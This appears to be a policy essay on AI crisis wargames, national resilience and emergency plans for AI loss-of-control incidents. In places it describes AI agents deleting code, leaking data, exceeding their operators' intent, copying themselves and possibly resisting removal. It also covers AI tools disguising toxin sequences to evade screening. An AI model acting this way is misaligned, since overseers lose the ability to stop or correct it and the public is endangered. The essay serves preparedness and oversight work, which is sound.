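*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on Viral Uplift, an exercise RAND ran ten times with 119 players. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI had merely increased an existing biological threat or changed its nature, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Even so, the capability they ranked highest was better disease surveillance and early warning, which would be useful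 whichever side was right and would also help with a natural outbreak.

That ranking is weak evidence for favouring general resilience over targeted preparation, because players did not have to pay for anything. The Robot Insurgency groups asked for seven capabilities and five playbooks without having to price any of them. Disease surveillance may well deserve more money, but the case for it has to rest on estimates of its costs and benefits. A game designer could get more useful rankings by giving players a fixed budget and a price list.

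### When the government has backed the company

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France that RAND Europe organised with AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers.

The crisis involves FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model whose developer the government has publicly supported and funded. Criminals are using the model for large-scale cyberattacks. In the first turn, the government has some influence over the developer, but using that influence means admitting a failure and damaging a company it had treated as a national asset. The government also has no reliable way to assess the model independently, so ministers have to trust the developer's account of the risks.

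In the second turn, a rival releases an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards. The government's influence over FlowGPT's developer is now of little use, because criminals can download the rival model even if FlowGPT is restricted. The players had minutes to adjust, but a real government might have four to seven months, which is how far open models have recently lagged behind closed ones on cyber tasks. That is long enough to prepare if officials expect the second model from the start.

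Officials spent much of the exercise debating whether they faced a national crisis or an unusually bad month of cybercrime, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. Britain had a similar problem when reports of AI-assisted attacks jumped in November 2026. Officials can do little with such reports until they agree on the level at which they will stop treating attacks as routine.

Players also could not decide which systems to protect first, because national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed those systems were to AI-enabled attacks. They thought specific, practical advice to the most exposed organisations would be more useful than a general public alert or silence. They debated whether to share intelligence with a few trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries, and found international negotiation too slow for the crisis.

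One of their suggestions is fairly easy to follow. A government that funds a developer or buys its products can require the company to share information about its models as a condition of the contract. The government has to include this requirement when it signs, because it may have no bargaining power left during a crisis.

Only 45 to 60 people took part in these sessions, and they all faced the same crisis, so the results are weak evidence of how other problems would unfold. But the participants were all senior policymakers, and when officials of that rank do not know who would declare a crisis, their governments should find out why.

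### Forty-three games about a race

Players in RAND's exercises cannot change what happens in the second turn. An older game, Intelligence Rising, gives players more influence over events. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, and compete to build "radically transformative AI". The game began in 2018 as free-form role-play and gained a formal structure the following year. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours.

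Teams in these exercises often stole one another's model weights or technical secrets. Company teams emphasised safety when talking to governments but often neglected it internally. Government teams made policy slowly, usually in reaction to events. Several teams often developed the most advanced AI at about the same time. Races frequently ended with the losing bloc using military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between rivals, but rivals often deceived one another even after signing agreements.

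These patterns are interesting because so many groups produced them, but the evidence comes mainly from a structured interview in which the three lead facilitators drew on what they had seen, and people tend to remember dramatic games better than dull ones. The game also starts with rivals seeking the same technology, so we would expect players to race. How their agreements broke down is more informative, because players had reasons to make them last.

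### Exercises that governments have run themselves

Governments publish much less about their own exercises, and what they publish tends to be short. CISA, the American agency that helps protect civilian networks and infrastructure, held the federal government's first AI tabletop exercise with private companies in June 2024. More than 50 experts from agencies and companies spent four hours at a Microsoft building in Virginia responding to a simulated security incident involving an AI system.

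The four-hour exercise had modest, practical results. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that CISA learned whom to contact at each company after an AI incident, and the companies learned whom to contact in government. Officials would badly need an up-to-date list of these contacts on the first day of a crisis.

In July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives played a war game in which China used AI to help attack American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). Legislators are useful players because they write the laws that give agencies emergency powers. Canada's Privy Council Office also co-hosted the 2025 workshop on extreme AI scenarios, though the workshop was meant more to explore possible futures than to rehearse a particular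 decision.

*G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the finance ministers of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, approved joint exercises on frontier AI and attacks on banks. Officials had not set a date for the exercises, according to *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026).

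AI companies hold rehearsals too, although not always for the same purpose. Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), citing Axios, reported that senior leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were rehearsing for a possible backlash from the public and Washington after an AI disaster. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that disabled something like banking or the internet. Governments would need those leaders' help during such an attack, which is a good reason to rehearse it together.

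### Gaps that appear in game after game

Players often find that they lack the power to act as they want, or do not know whether they have it. The Robot Insurgency groups wanted to shut down privately owned machines, many of them perhaps imported, but had no established way to do so and no rules for using force against an AI agent. European officials had no agreed point at which emergency arrangements would begin. Parliaments and legal advisers can settle much of this in advance, and several proposed emergency procedures are meant to do so.

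Uncertainty about the attacker also slows players down in games without runaway AI. In a set of cyber wargames described in a report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), players responded more slowly and tentatively the less sure they were that a government was behind an attack. One player said, "We need to stall for time, yet take forceful action." British ministers faced similar uncertainty after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

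AI adds a further difficulty, because investigators who find out which model carried out an attack still need to know whether somebody ordered it. Players in Robot Insurgency asked for a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. This would probably require records that only the developer or the owners of the affected networks hold.

Governments also depend on companies for most of what they know about the technology. American players thought a team that could analyse a rogue model quickly might have to include AI companies, because most of the talent works there. In Two Moonshots, the government had to judge a company's claim to have built AGI while that company was asking it for help. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends more AI expertise inside government and continued wargaming. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory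 Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) argues that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time, and uses five RAND exercises to study what businesses and civil society could do themselves.

Agreement between the games is weaker evidence than it may seem, because many of them involved RAND staff or used the Day After format and could easily share blind spots. The finding about companies is the best supported, because government testers depend on developers in the same way outside the games.

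### What a game can and cannot show

Games are good at revealing gaps in preparation. If a dozen experienced officials cannot explain how the government would shut down a fleet of infected delivery robots, then either no plan exists or the people who would need it have never heard of it. Someone can then ask the responsible department which is true. Games are also a cheap way to find out what information decision-makers will ask for and where they will disagree.

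Even a unanimous result is limited evidence when it comes from only four groups. All four Robot Insurgency groups called for cooperation with China in the second turn, but there would be about a 5% chance of this even if only 47% of all such groups would do so. Ten out of ten would be stronger evidence, because the share of all such groups calling for cooperation would have to be 74% to give the same 5% chance. Both calculations assume that the groups are a random sample and that each faced the same exercise, but RAND made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs.

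Repeating a tabletop exercise cannot show how likely its crisis is, because the designers decided that the crisis would happen. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND set Robot Insurgency in late 2025 or early 2026, and no such attack happened in that period. This does not count against the game, just as the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 does not confirm it.

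After spending hours inside a story, people find it hard to separate how plausible it feels from how likely it is. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that running the game Intelligence Rising greatly increased their concern about an AI race, particularly the chance that it would lead to war. Watching dozens of groups stumble into that danger may have helped them understand it better. But the game was about a race, and repeated exposure could have made the same outcome feel more probable even if the real odds were low.

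Games are also poor evidence of what real leaders would do, because players who recommend war don't have to live with the casualties. Facilitators of Intelligence Rising found that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. In Robot Insurgency, 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, seven of whom had served at the level they were portraying. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Nine of the 12 players in the third run were junior analysts, while all 11 in the fourth came from government. The fourth group's advice is therefore better evidence of how officials think, but it doesn't show how they would behave under real pressure.

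Designers can learn more about behaviour by turning games into experiments. A commentary for the European Leadership Network, a think tank, urges governments to fund experimental wargames to study how AI affects people's decisions in a crisis. Smith and colleagues suggest something similar for Robot Insurgency, giving future players better-protected infrastructure or better tools for identifying the attacker. If groups with those tools gave different advice from groups without them, a government would have some reason to invest in the tools.

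This would take many participants, however. Suppose better tools raised the share of groups choosing cooperation with China from 50% to 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference, researchers would need about 40 groups with the tools and 40 without, or 800 people at ten players per group. RAND has run enough sessions to make this feasible, but it could not recruit enough former cabinet members for all of them.

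### How games go wrong

The design of an exercise can determine its findings. Robot Insurgency withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, revealed it in the second, and listed attribution first among the decisions players had to make. Its main finding was that attribution mattered. The finding is probably correct, since other wargames support it, but this one could hardly have produced a different result. The exercise is more informative about things its designers had not planned for, such as when one group noticed that its communications might not work.

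A designer's general beliefs can have the same effect. NTI (2025), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, ran an exercise on AI and biology for senior leaders at the Munich Security Conference. In the introduction to its report, NTI argues that institutions such as the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons, are not agile enough to deal with the problem. Readers of such reports should check whether the scenario gave those institutions a fair chance to help.

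Games in which players' choices affect the story have another weakness, because someone has to decide what each choice leads to. A facilitator who thinks treaties always fail can make every treaty fail. Professional wargamers have worried about this for years. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), a paper on using wargame methods to improve how AI systems grade work, cites a 2004 study called *Wargame Pathologies* and an article by Downes-Martin whose title calls adjudication the "diabolus in machina" (devil in the machine). RAND's fixed scripts avoid this problem, but the second turn is the same whatever the players decided in the first, so the exercise cannot test whether their advice would have worked.

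An opponent who is free to adapt offers a partial solution. In *Red Kraken*, an exercise by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, an AI agent played China. It first disrupted the contractors who move supplies for the American military. While the American side tried to defend a wide range of targets, the agent switched to undefended logistics software and went after the data used to schedule cargo and forecast demand. An adaptive player like this can expose weaknesses that a scriptwriter would overlook, but one AI model's choices may not resemble Beijing's.

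The choice of players matters as much as the script. RAND began with officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added people from other national security agencies, policymakers who had shown an interest in AI, and people recommended by its own experts or earlier invitees. This is a sensible way to find informed players, but it probably leaves out officials who think AI threats are exaggerated, some of whom would be in the real meeting. A government can correct for this more easily than a think tank because it can order sceptics to attend.

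The most wasteful failure is not acting on what an exercise revealed, as happened with several of Britain's pandemic exercises before Covid-19. RAND writes for policymakers in general, so no particular official has a duty to respond to its lists of missing capabilities. CISA did better in 2024 because it had already planned to use the lessons of its exercise in a guide to handling AI security incidents, which it published in January 2025.

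West and Gologorsky (2026) argue in *Train as you fight* that agencies need realistic, military-style exercises because checklists and response plans do not reveal their blind spots. A government could assign each gap that a game exposes to a named official with a deadline, then run the same crisis again a year later with different players. If the new group also asks how to shut down the robots and nobody can answer, the official responsible would have to explain why the gap remains.

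## Building resilience that does not depend on a forecast

Players in the RAND exercises often asked for things that would be useful no matter who was attacking, such as secure communications and backup systems. Resilience work means building these before anyone knows which crisis is coming. Planners start with a service that has to continue, such as clean water or hospital care, and ask how it would run if its computers, suppliers or staff were suddenly unavailable. They can largely ignore who might cause the failure, but they still have to consider the broad type of threat, because face masks don't protect against malicious software.

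### Cyberattacks

The quickest defence is patching, or installing the fix for a software flaw before an attacker can exploit it. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered American federal agencies to patch their most dangerous flaws faster. It warned that AI may shorten the time between the release of a fix and the first attacks on unpatched systems.

As CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* explains, agencies have to ask four questions about each flaw:

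- Is the affected system exposed to the internet?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Would the attack give control of the system?
- Are attackers already using it?

If every answer is yes, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether someone has already broken in. CISA found that only 1% of the flaws at one large agency were this urgent, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Agencies are supposed to make time for urgent fixes by postponing the others.

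Agencies have until 7 December 2026, 180 days after the order, to meet the new deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for its matching rules to become compulsory. CyberScoop cites Verizon's finding that in 2025 organisations completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a complete fix was 43 days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run that list at CISA, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline.

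The three-day patching rule also assumes that a fix exists, as the law firm Wiley points out in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*. If an attacker's AI model finds a flaw that nobody else knows about, defenders have nothing to install. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends using AI to find and repair flaws first, and early access to Claude Mythos gave some defenders a head start. But CSIS acknowledges that the best results so far come from pilots and controlled settings. It expects small water and power companies to lag because they lack money and expertise, and their old control systems often need custom repairs.

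Other measures limit the damage when patching fails. Segmentation divides a network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest. CISA's CI Fortify programme, launched in May 2026, goes further. SecurityWeek's *CISA Launches ‘CI Fortify’ to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for Geopolitical Cyber Conflict* reports that the programme asks operators to assume that the internet and their suppliers are unreliable and that attackers are already inside the computers that control physical machinery. Operators should be able to cut those computers off from other networks and still provide essential services for weeks or months. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) sets a specific target of three months and also asks operators to be able to rebuild vital systems quickly.

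Before an operator can safely disconnect anything, it must find out which machines are vital and where to cut the connections. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* adds that operators should identify their most important customers, including military ones, and decide how much service to guarantee. CyberScoop reports that CISA will assess some operators itself. The programme is voluntary, but Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) warns that regulators, insurers and courts may judge a company by it after an attack.

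Isolation does not remove an intruder who is already inside, so operators also need backups. Attackers can encrypt or delete a backup that is connected to the network, and a copy made after the break-in may contain their software. Operators therefore need to keep offline copies of different ages and practise restoring them.

Staff may have to run the service by hand in the meantime. In May 2021 criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the American East Coast, and the company shut the pipeline for several days. In *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), retired US Army officer George Franco suggests that poor planning for a manual shutdown and restart may have been a key lapse.

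### Biological attacks

Laboratories can order specific stretches of DNA from commercial suppliers. In DNA synthesis screening, the supplier compares each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it. Screening could stop a novice early and at little cost, but a determined buyer will look for a supplier that does not check. Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024.

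Surveillance aims to detect an outbreak while it is still small. An ordinary laboratory test looks for one known pathogen, but genetic sequencing can read whatever is in a sample of sewage or a patient's blood, so it can also detect one nobody has seen before. In its Resilience Action Plan, a programme to help the country withstand emergencies of all kinds, the UK Government (2025) reported that it had created a "Biothreats Radar" that combines data on human, animal and plant health, and a group of laboratories that looks for signs of deliberate misuse. It also committed more than £1 billion to a network of National Biosecurity Centres.

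Protective equipment is useful before scientists have identified the pathogen, because a good respirator filters out many kinds of airborne particles. Buying it in a crisis is expensive. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that the British health department lost about three-quarters of the £12 billion it spent on protective equipment in the first year of Covid-19, through inflated prices and equipment that did not meet requirements.

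Britain approved its first Covid-19 vaccine almost 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, which was extremely fast by earlier standards. The government now aims to deploy vaccines, drugs or other medical countermeasures within 100 days of a future pandemic. It is offering up to £520 million in grants to companies that make medicines, tests and medical equipment in Britain, including those that put vaccines into vials. A factory that can switch between vaccines adds to general resilience, even though each vaccine is a targeted measure.

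### Armed forces with damaged networks

Modern armed forces rely on satellite positioning and data links, which an opponent will try to disrupt. In May 2024 the Washington Post, citing confidential Ukrainian assessments, reported that Russian jamming had cut the hit rate of American GPS-guided Excalibur shells to below 10%. An opponent with more capable AI might find such weaknesses sooner.

Franco describes an American military rule known as PACE, for primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. A unit might plan to use a satellite link, then long-range radio, then a field telephone and finally a messenger. If each method had a 10% chance of failing and the failures were independent, all four would fail once in 10,000 times. But if there were a 2% chance that one event would disable all four, total failure would be at least 200 times as likely. The backups should therefore have as little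 in common as possible.

Troops also have to practise using backup methods. Commanders can switch off networks without warning during an exercise, and can explain the purpose of a mission beforehand so that units know what to do when nobody can reach them. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars in 2015, about a decade after dropping the subject. The main drawback of such training is that it takes time troops could have spent learning to use their newest equipment.

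### AI agents that go wrong

Some measures would limit the damage from an AI agent even if nobody knew whether it was malfunctioning or following a criminal's orders. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, suggests that companies restrict what each agent can access, record what it does and keep a way to stop it. They can also limit how fast it acts. A purchasing agent limited to ten orders an hour cannot place thousands of unwanted ones before anyone notices.

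Data centres need a way to shut down one customer's AI system while leaving others running. Jackson, a researcher at RAND, notes that when many customers share a building, it is hard to tell whose system is misbehaving. An operator that can only switch off everything might take a hospital's records offline along with the misbehaving system. Like the players in Robot Insurgency, local officials may not know whether they have the legal power to order a full shutdown.

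### Lead times

Lead time is the time between deciding on a protective measure and having it in place. Governments often publish either a target date or a cost for a measure, but not both.

| Measure | Published time or target | Published cost |
|---|---|---|
| Faster patching in US federal agencies | 180 days to meet the new deadlines | None given |
| Britain's cyber strategy for the energy sector | Four years from June 2026 | None given |
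| Britain's planned improvements in pandemic preparedness | By 2030 | No total given |
| Grants for making medicines and medical equipment in Britain | No completion date given | Up to £520 million |
| National Biosecurity Centres | No completion date given | More than £1 billion |

A government that waits to act until a dangerous closed model appears may have only four to seven months before an open-weight model matches it. That is enough time to change its patching procedures, train staff in manual operation and buy some equipment, but not to build a laboratory or replace the control systems of hundreds of water companies. It has to begin those longer projects without knowing which model, if any, will make them necessary.

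### Why accidents may be normal

Jackson expects damaging AI incidents to become a regular part of life, partly because of a theory that the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents no matter how many safety devices their owners install.

These systems are interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that their parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee. For example, two small faults might together start a fire and silence the fire alarm. Tight coupling means that one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a cancelled lecture does not close the library. Adding safety devices to a complex system can make it less safe, because each device is another part that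 can interact with the rest.

AI agents can add to both complexity and coupling. Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent misreads a stock count and orders a year's supply of a drug. The supplier's agent accepts the order and diverts the drug from other hospitals, whose agents notice the shortage and place large orders of their own. The drug may run out before any person checks the orders, even though every agent did its job apart from the first misreading.

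Perrow's theory does not show that such accidents will be frequent. Perrow used "normal" to describe the nature of the system, not how often it failed, and considered these accidents rare. Jackson therefore needs other evidence that they will be frequent, and cites news reports of agents deleting companies' code and leaking sensitive information. Jackson also cites a Deloitte survey of firms using AI, in which only one in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The news reports show that accidents happen, but nobody can calculate an accident rate from them without knowing how many agents are in use.

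The number of agents is a better reason to expect frequent accidents. If ten million agents each made one serious mistake in 100,000 working days, there would be 100 serious mistakes a day. Most might do little harm, but a few would happen in complex, tightly coupled systems.

Other researchers have challenged Perrow by studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are also complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. They credit constant training, spare capacity and a culture in which junior staff can stop an operation. Companies could copy these practices when they use AI. But carrier crews had decades to learn how their equipment failed, while a company may replace its AI model every few months.

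### Competing on what is left after the damage

Jackson then applies this expectation of accidents to national power. RAND researchers describe competition over AI as five races: to develop artificial general intelligence, use AI throughout the economy, dominate the global AI market, gain military power from AI, and avoid a contest in cutting corners on safety. Jackson argues that a country that wins the race to develop advanced AI has only begun to collect the benefits, that accidents will cancel out some of them, and that the net benefit is what matters in the long run.

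Suppose Country A gets advanced AI first. It gains 100 a year and loses 40 to incidents, leaving 60. Country B starts two years later and gains only 90 a year, but it manages the risks better and loses 15, leaving 75.

| End of year | A's running total | B's running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 0 |
| 5 | 300 | 225 |
| 10 | 600 | 600 |
| 11 | 660 | 675 |
| 15 | 900 | 975 |

B catches up at the end of year ten and is ahead from then on. In Jackson's own illustration, the second country has a much smaller advantage, with losses only 5% lower than the leader's, and it still overtakes eventually. Resilience is worth most in the futures where AI does the most damage. If a country gains 100 and loses 95, cutting its losses by 5% nearly doubles its net benefit, from 5 to 9.75. If it loses only 10, the same percentage cut raises its net benefit from 90 to 90.5.

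The result for A and B is sensitive to its assumptions. B's resilience is free in the example, unless its cost explains why B gains 10 less than A. If B had to spend another 10 a year on resilience, it would not catch up until the end of year 26, and if it had to spend 15, it never would. If A learned from its accidents and cut its annual losses from 40 to 30, B would need 30 years to catch up.

A more basic objection is that A might use its two-year lead to gain a permanent military or economic advantage, as some players in Two Moonshots feared. Jackson deliberately sets aside such extremes, along with human extinction, to focus on the possibilities in between. B may also be unable to keep the effects of A's accidents outside its borders. The argument is strongest for a country like Britain, which is unlikely to be the first to develop the most advanced AI but will be affected by it anyway.

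Jackson found that American, Chinese and European Commission strategies all include measures to manage AI risks, but none treats managing them well as a source of national advantage. Individual companies have a weaker incentive than nations to manage these risks, because a company that pays to secure its systems may still suffer if a supplier has not, and some of the benefit of its spending goes to its customers and neighbours. Governments can correct this with subsidies, liability rules or compulsory standards.

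### What Britain's programme does

The British government's Resilience Action Plan takes an "all hazards" approach, which means building systems that would be useful in many kinds of emergency. The plan's three aims are to keep assessing how resilient the country is, to help the whole of society prepare, and to strengthen the public bodies that respond to emergencies.

The UK government's 2025 resilience plan barely covers frontier AI. It mentions AI-enabled scientific tools as one reason biological threats are changing, and a local project in north-east England exploring how AI could make communities more resilient. The Cabinet Office's July 2026 progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan*, has one paragraph on AI and new technology. It covers jobs, social trust, cyberattacks and deepfakes, and includes a promise to "explore the challenges". Neither document sets out a measure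 against loss of control or names anyone to shut down a runaway agent.

The British government has done a good deal of general preparation. In 2025 it held Exercise PEGASUS, the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history, and used the early findings in a pandemic strategy published the following March. It has trained more than 4,500 civil servants in crisis management since 2023. It is also updating its "War Books", which set out what each department would do in a conflict, and plans a national home defence exercise for 2027.

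Much of the money in the plan is for particular risks. The two largest sums are £4.2 billion over three years for protection against flooding and coastal erosion, and the £1 billion for biosecurity centres. By comparison, a scheme to strengthen emergency planning in five areas of England, partly by appointing chief resilience officers, received £2.55 million in its first year and £3.5 million in its second. These figures do not cover all spending on resilience, and flood walls cost more than staff, but they suggest that ministers find it easier to fund protection against a specific danger, even in a plan for all hazards.

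Measurement is the programme's weakest part. In 2025 the government admitted that it had no common method for measuring national resilience. It promised to develop a national baseline, using data on households, communities and organisations, and a Cyber Resilience Index for critical infrastructure. The progress report a year later describes a trial of the index due in 2026 but does not mention the baseline.

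Officials have made more progress in checking their own preparations. With help from the Government Office for Science, a new team challenged the government's assessment of all 23 of its emergency response capabilities. The Cabinet Office says it is acting on the "systemic findings" but does not explain what they were. Most of the other achievements it lists are strategies, exercises and training courses. These may well help, but counting them does not show whether, for example, a hospital could treat patients for a week without its computers.

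One alternative is a method that RAND developed for the Netherlands, which the British plan describes favourably. Experts judge how well the country can prepare for, absorb, recover from and adapt to a shock, separately for physical, information, cognitive and social risks. This gives 16 judgements, which can reveal a gap that a single score would hide. The judgements are still opinions, but officials could check some of them with drills that measure how long a service runs without its network and how long staff take to restore it from backups.

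### What resilience cannot fix

Resilience is expensive because it requires spare capacity, which looks like waste in every year without a crisis. Jackson acknowledges that manual systems are less efficient than the AI they back up and that maintaining both costs money. But Jackson also points out that many of the measures are useful even if the feared AI incident never happens, and that most work before anyone has identified the attacker. This is a good argument for some spending, but it could be used to justify any amount. Ministers need to set a target, such as 30 days of hospital care without outside networks, and compare its cost with that of a shorter period.

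Another objection is that some measures will arrive too late. AI could become much more dangerous before Britain finishes its pandemic improvements in 2030. The best answer is to start the slow projects now and take quicker measures in the meantime. A water company can print its operating instructions, bring back retired staff to train their successors and test its backups long before it can replace its control system.

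Engineered pathogens are a harder problem. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, at almost no cost per copy. A vaccine has to be designed, tested, manufactured and injected into people one at a time, and some will refuse it. Someone with an AI model and a laboratory might also design a pathogen to resist existing vaccines and drugs.

Measures that slow the spread of any disease can provide some of the time needed to develop a vaccine. If an outbreak started with 100 cases and doubled every week, there would be about two million cases after 100 days. If respirators, better ventilation and early detection stretched the doubling time to four weeks, there would be about 1,200. Real outbreaks do not grow so neatly, and these measures might work less well against a pathogen designed to spread easily. But they make the 100-day vaccine target far more useful, although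 a biological attack would still be harder to repair than a software flaw.

An opponent, unlike a flood, can adapt to a defence. Criminals often look for a company's backups before they encrypt its files. CSIS warns that attackers can also trick defensive AI systems with carefully worded instructions or corrupted data. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in the journal Science that AI design tools could disguise the genetic sequences of known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. Suppliers updated the software, but about 3% of the designs most likely to work still got through.

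Defenders can adapt too, as the suppliers did, if they keep paying people to attack their systems and fix the weaknesses they find. They can also use several different defences, so an opponent who defeats one has to start again on the next. Both methods become less reliable against an AI system that plans faster than the people defending against it. Backups and manual controls might keep water and power running for some weeks, but officials would still need legal authority and technical means to shut the AI system down.

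## Writing the emergency plan in advance

An emergency plan records decisions that officials would otherwise have to make in the middle of a crisis. For an AI emergency, they need to agree beforehand on:

- what counts as an emergency;
- who leads the response;
- which events trigger which actions;
- what legal powers ministers can use;
- how to reach the companies involved at any hour; and
- who tells allies and rivals, and how.

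Governments have long had answers to most of these questions for floods and epidemics but have few for AI. Gruetzemacher (2026), who also studied the Intelligence Rising games, points out that extensive work exists on preventing loss of control but very little on what to do after it happens.

### Detection, escalation and containment

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025) divides the response into three stages and finds serious gaps in each.

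Detection means noticing that people may be losing control of a system. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which AI abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs matter most. Developers do most of the testing and monitoring themselves, with few independent checks. Anyone can also modify an open-weight model and run it unobserved. The study recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Four months later, Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reported that policymakers still had no shared definition they could act on, although the term already appeared in California law.

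The definition determines when an emergency plan starts, as well as how the risk is scored. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about several incidents that summer in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended. Britain would have activated an emergency plan several times in 2026 if the plan covered any such agent, but never if it covered only systems that nobody can stop.

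Escalation means passing a warning to people with the authority to act on it. Somani and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks handle this inconsistently, and that no clear threshold exists for starting an emergency response. They want developers to write escalation procedures and practise them, and governments to consider compulsory reporting and protect whistleblowers. In a fictional scenario from *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), worried employees at a leading AI company do not know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Wasil and colleagues propose a government hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, and inspectors who work inside the companies, as inspectors do at American nuclear plants.

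Containment means stopping the system from doing more harm. Somani and colleagues say that ordinary cyber defences are essential but may not be enough, especially if the system has gained control of large resources before anyone notices. They recommend that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures and that researchers look for better ones. For now, officials can decide who gives the order to stop a system, but they cannot be sure it will work.

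### How China has added AI to its emergency system

China uses one legal framework for natural disasters, industrial accidents and epidemics. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. In February 2025 a new national emergency plan put AI security incidents on the same list as earthquakes and infectious diseases.

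In November 2025 six researchers, four of them at Chinese universities, published *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a proposal for using this framework to prepare for AI disasters. Their revised and renamed version, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), recommends that the government require every frontier developer to have a frontier safety policy. This policy lists dangerous abilities and the measures the developer will take if a model reaches each one. For example, a company might promise to tighten the security around a model's weights if the model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

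That policy would cover the first phase. In the second, developers would test their models regularly and watch for suspicious requests, and data centre operators would look for signs of an AI system copying itself. In the third, the developer would restrict access to the dangerous model and inform regulators. Afterwards, investigators would look for the causes without blaming individuals, and staff would rehearse past incidents and near misses.

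The third phase is the least convincing for China. Zhang and colleagues point out that Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people in 2024 after a problem with its output. Google could do this because it ran the model on its own computers, but many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so their developers cannot withdraw them. Zhang and colleagues say they are more interested in fire-resistant buildings than in fire escapes, and their proposal has little to offer once an open model is causing the emergency.

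China has adopted the structure but not the main recommendation. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services, which use the four phases, ten types of incident and four levels of severity. The committee also added "prevent loss of control" to its non-binding AI safety framework. The next month China added AI risk monitoring to its Cybersecurity Law. But Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules still deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security. In the 2026 version, they were still asking regulators to require safety policies and tests for catastrophic risks.

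Early in 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through technology companies and local governments in China. The national computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand its users and delete emails or important production data, and the central government restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. The response was a small rehearsal for an AI emergency. It showed that Beijing could act quickly against an agent in organisations it controls, but OpenClaw did not resist removal, so the episode did not show how Beijing would handle an agent that did.

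Compulsory policies would be more reliable than promises. According to Zhang and colleagues, eight of the 20 companies that agreed at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

### Narrow and broad triggers

A trigger is an observable event, agreed in advance, that sets a planned response in motion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers severity levels that planners could use. At level 5, control mechanisms have failed, attempts to correct the system do not work and few ways of containing it remain. By then most of a plan would be useless, so the first triggers have to come much earlier. A British plan might include these:

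| Trigger | Planned action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A credible report that an agent is acting outside its operators' control | Specialists start work and ask the developer for its records | Duty official |
| The agent enters the network of an essential service | The service disconnects affected systems for up to 12 hours | Duty official |
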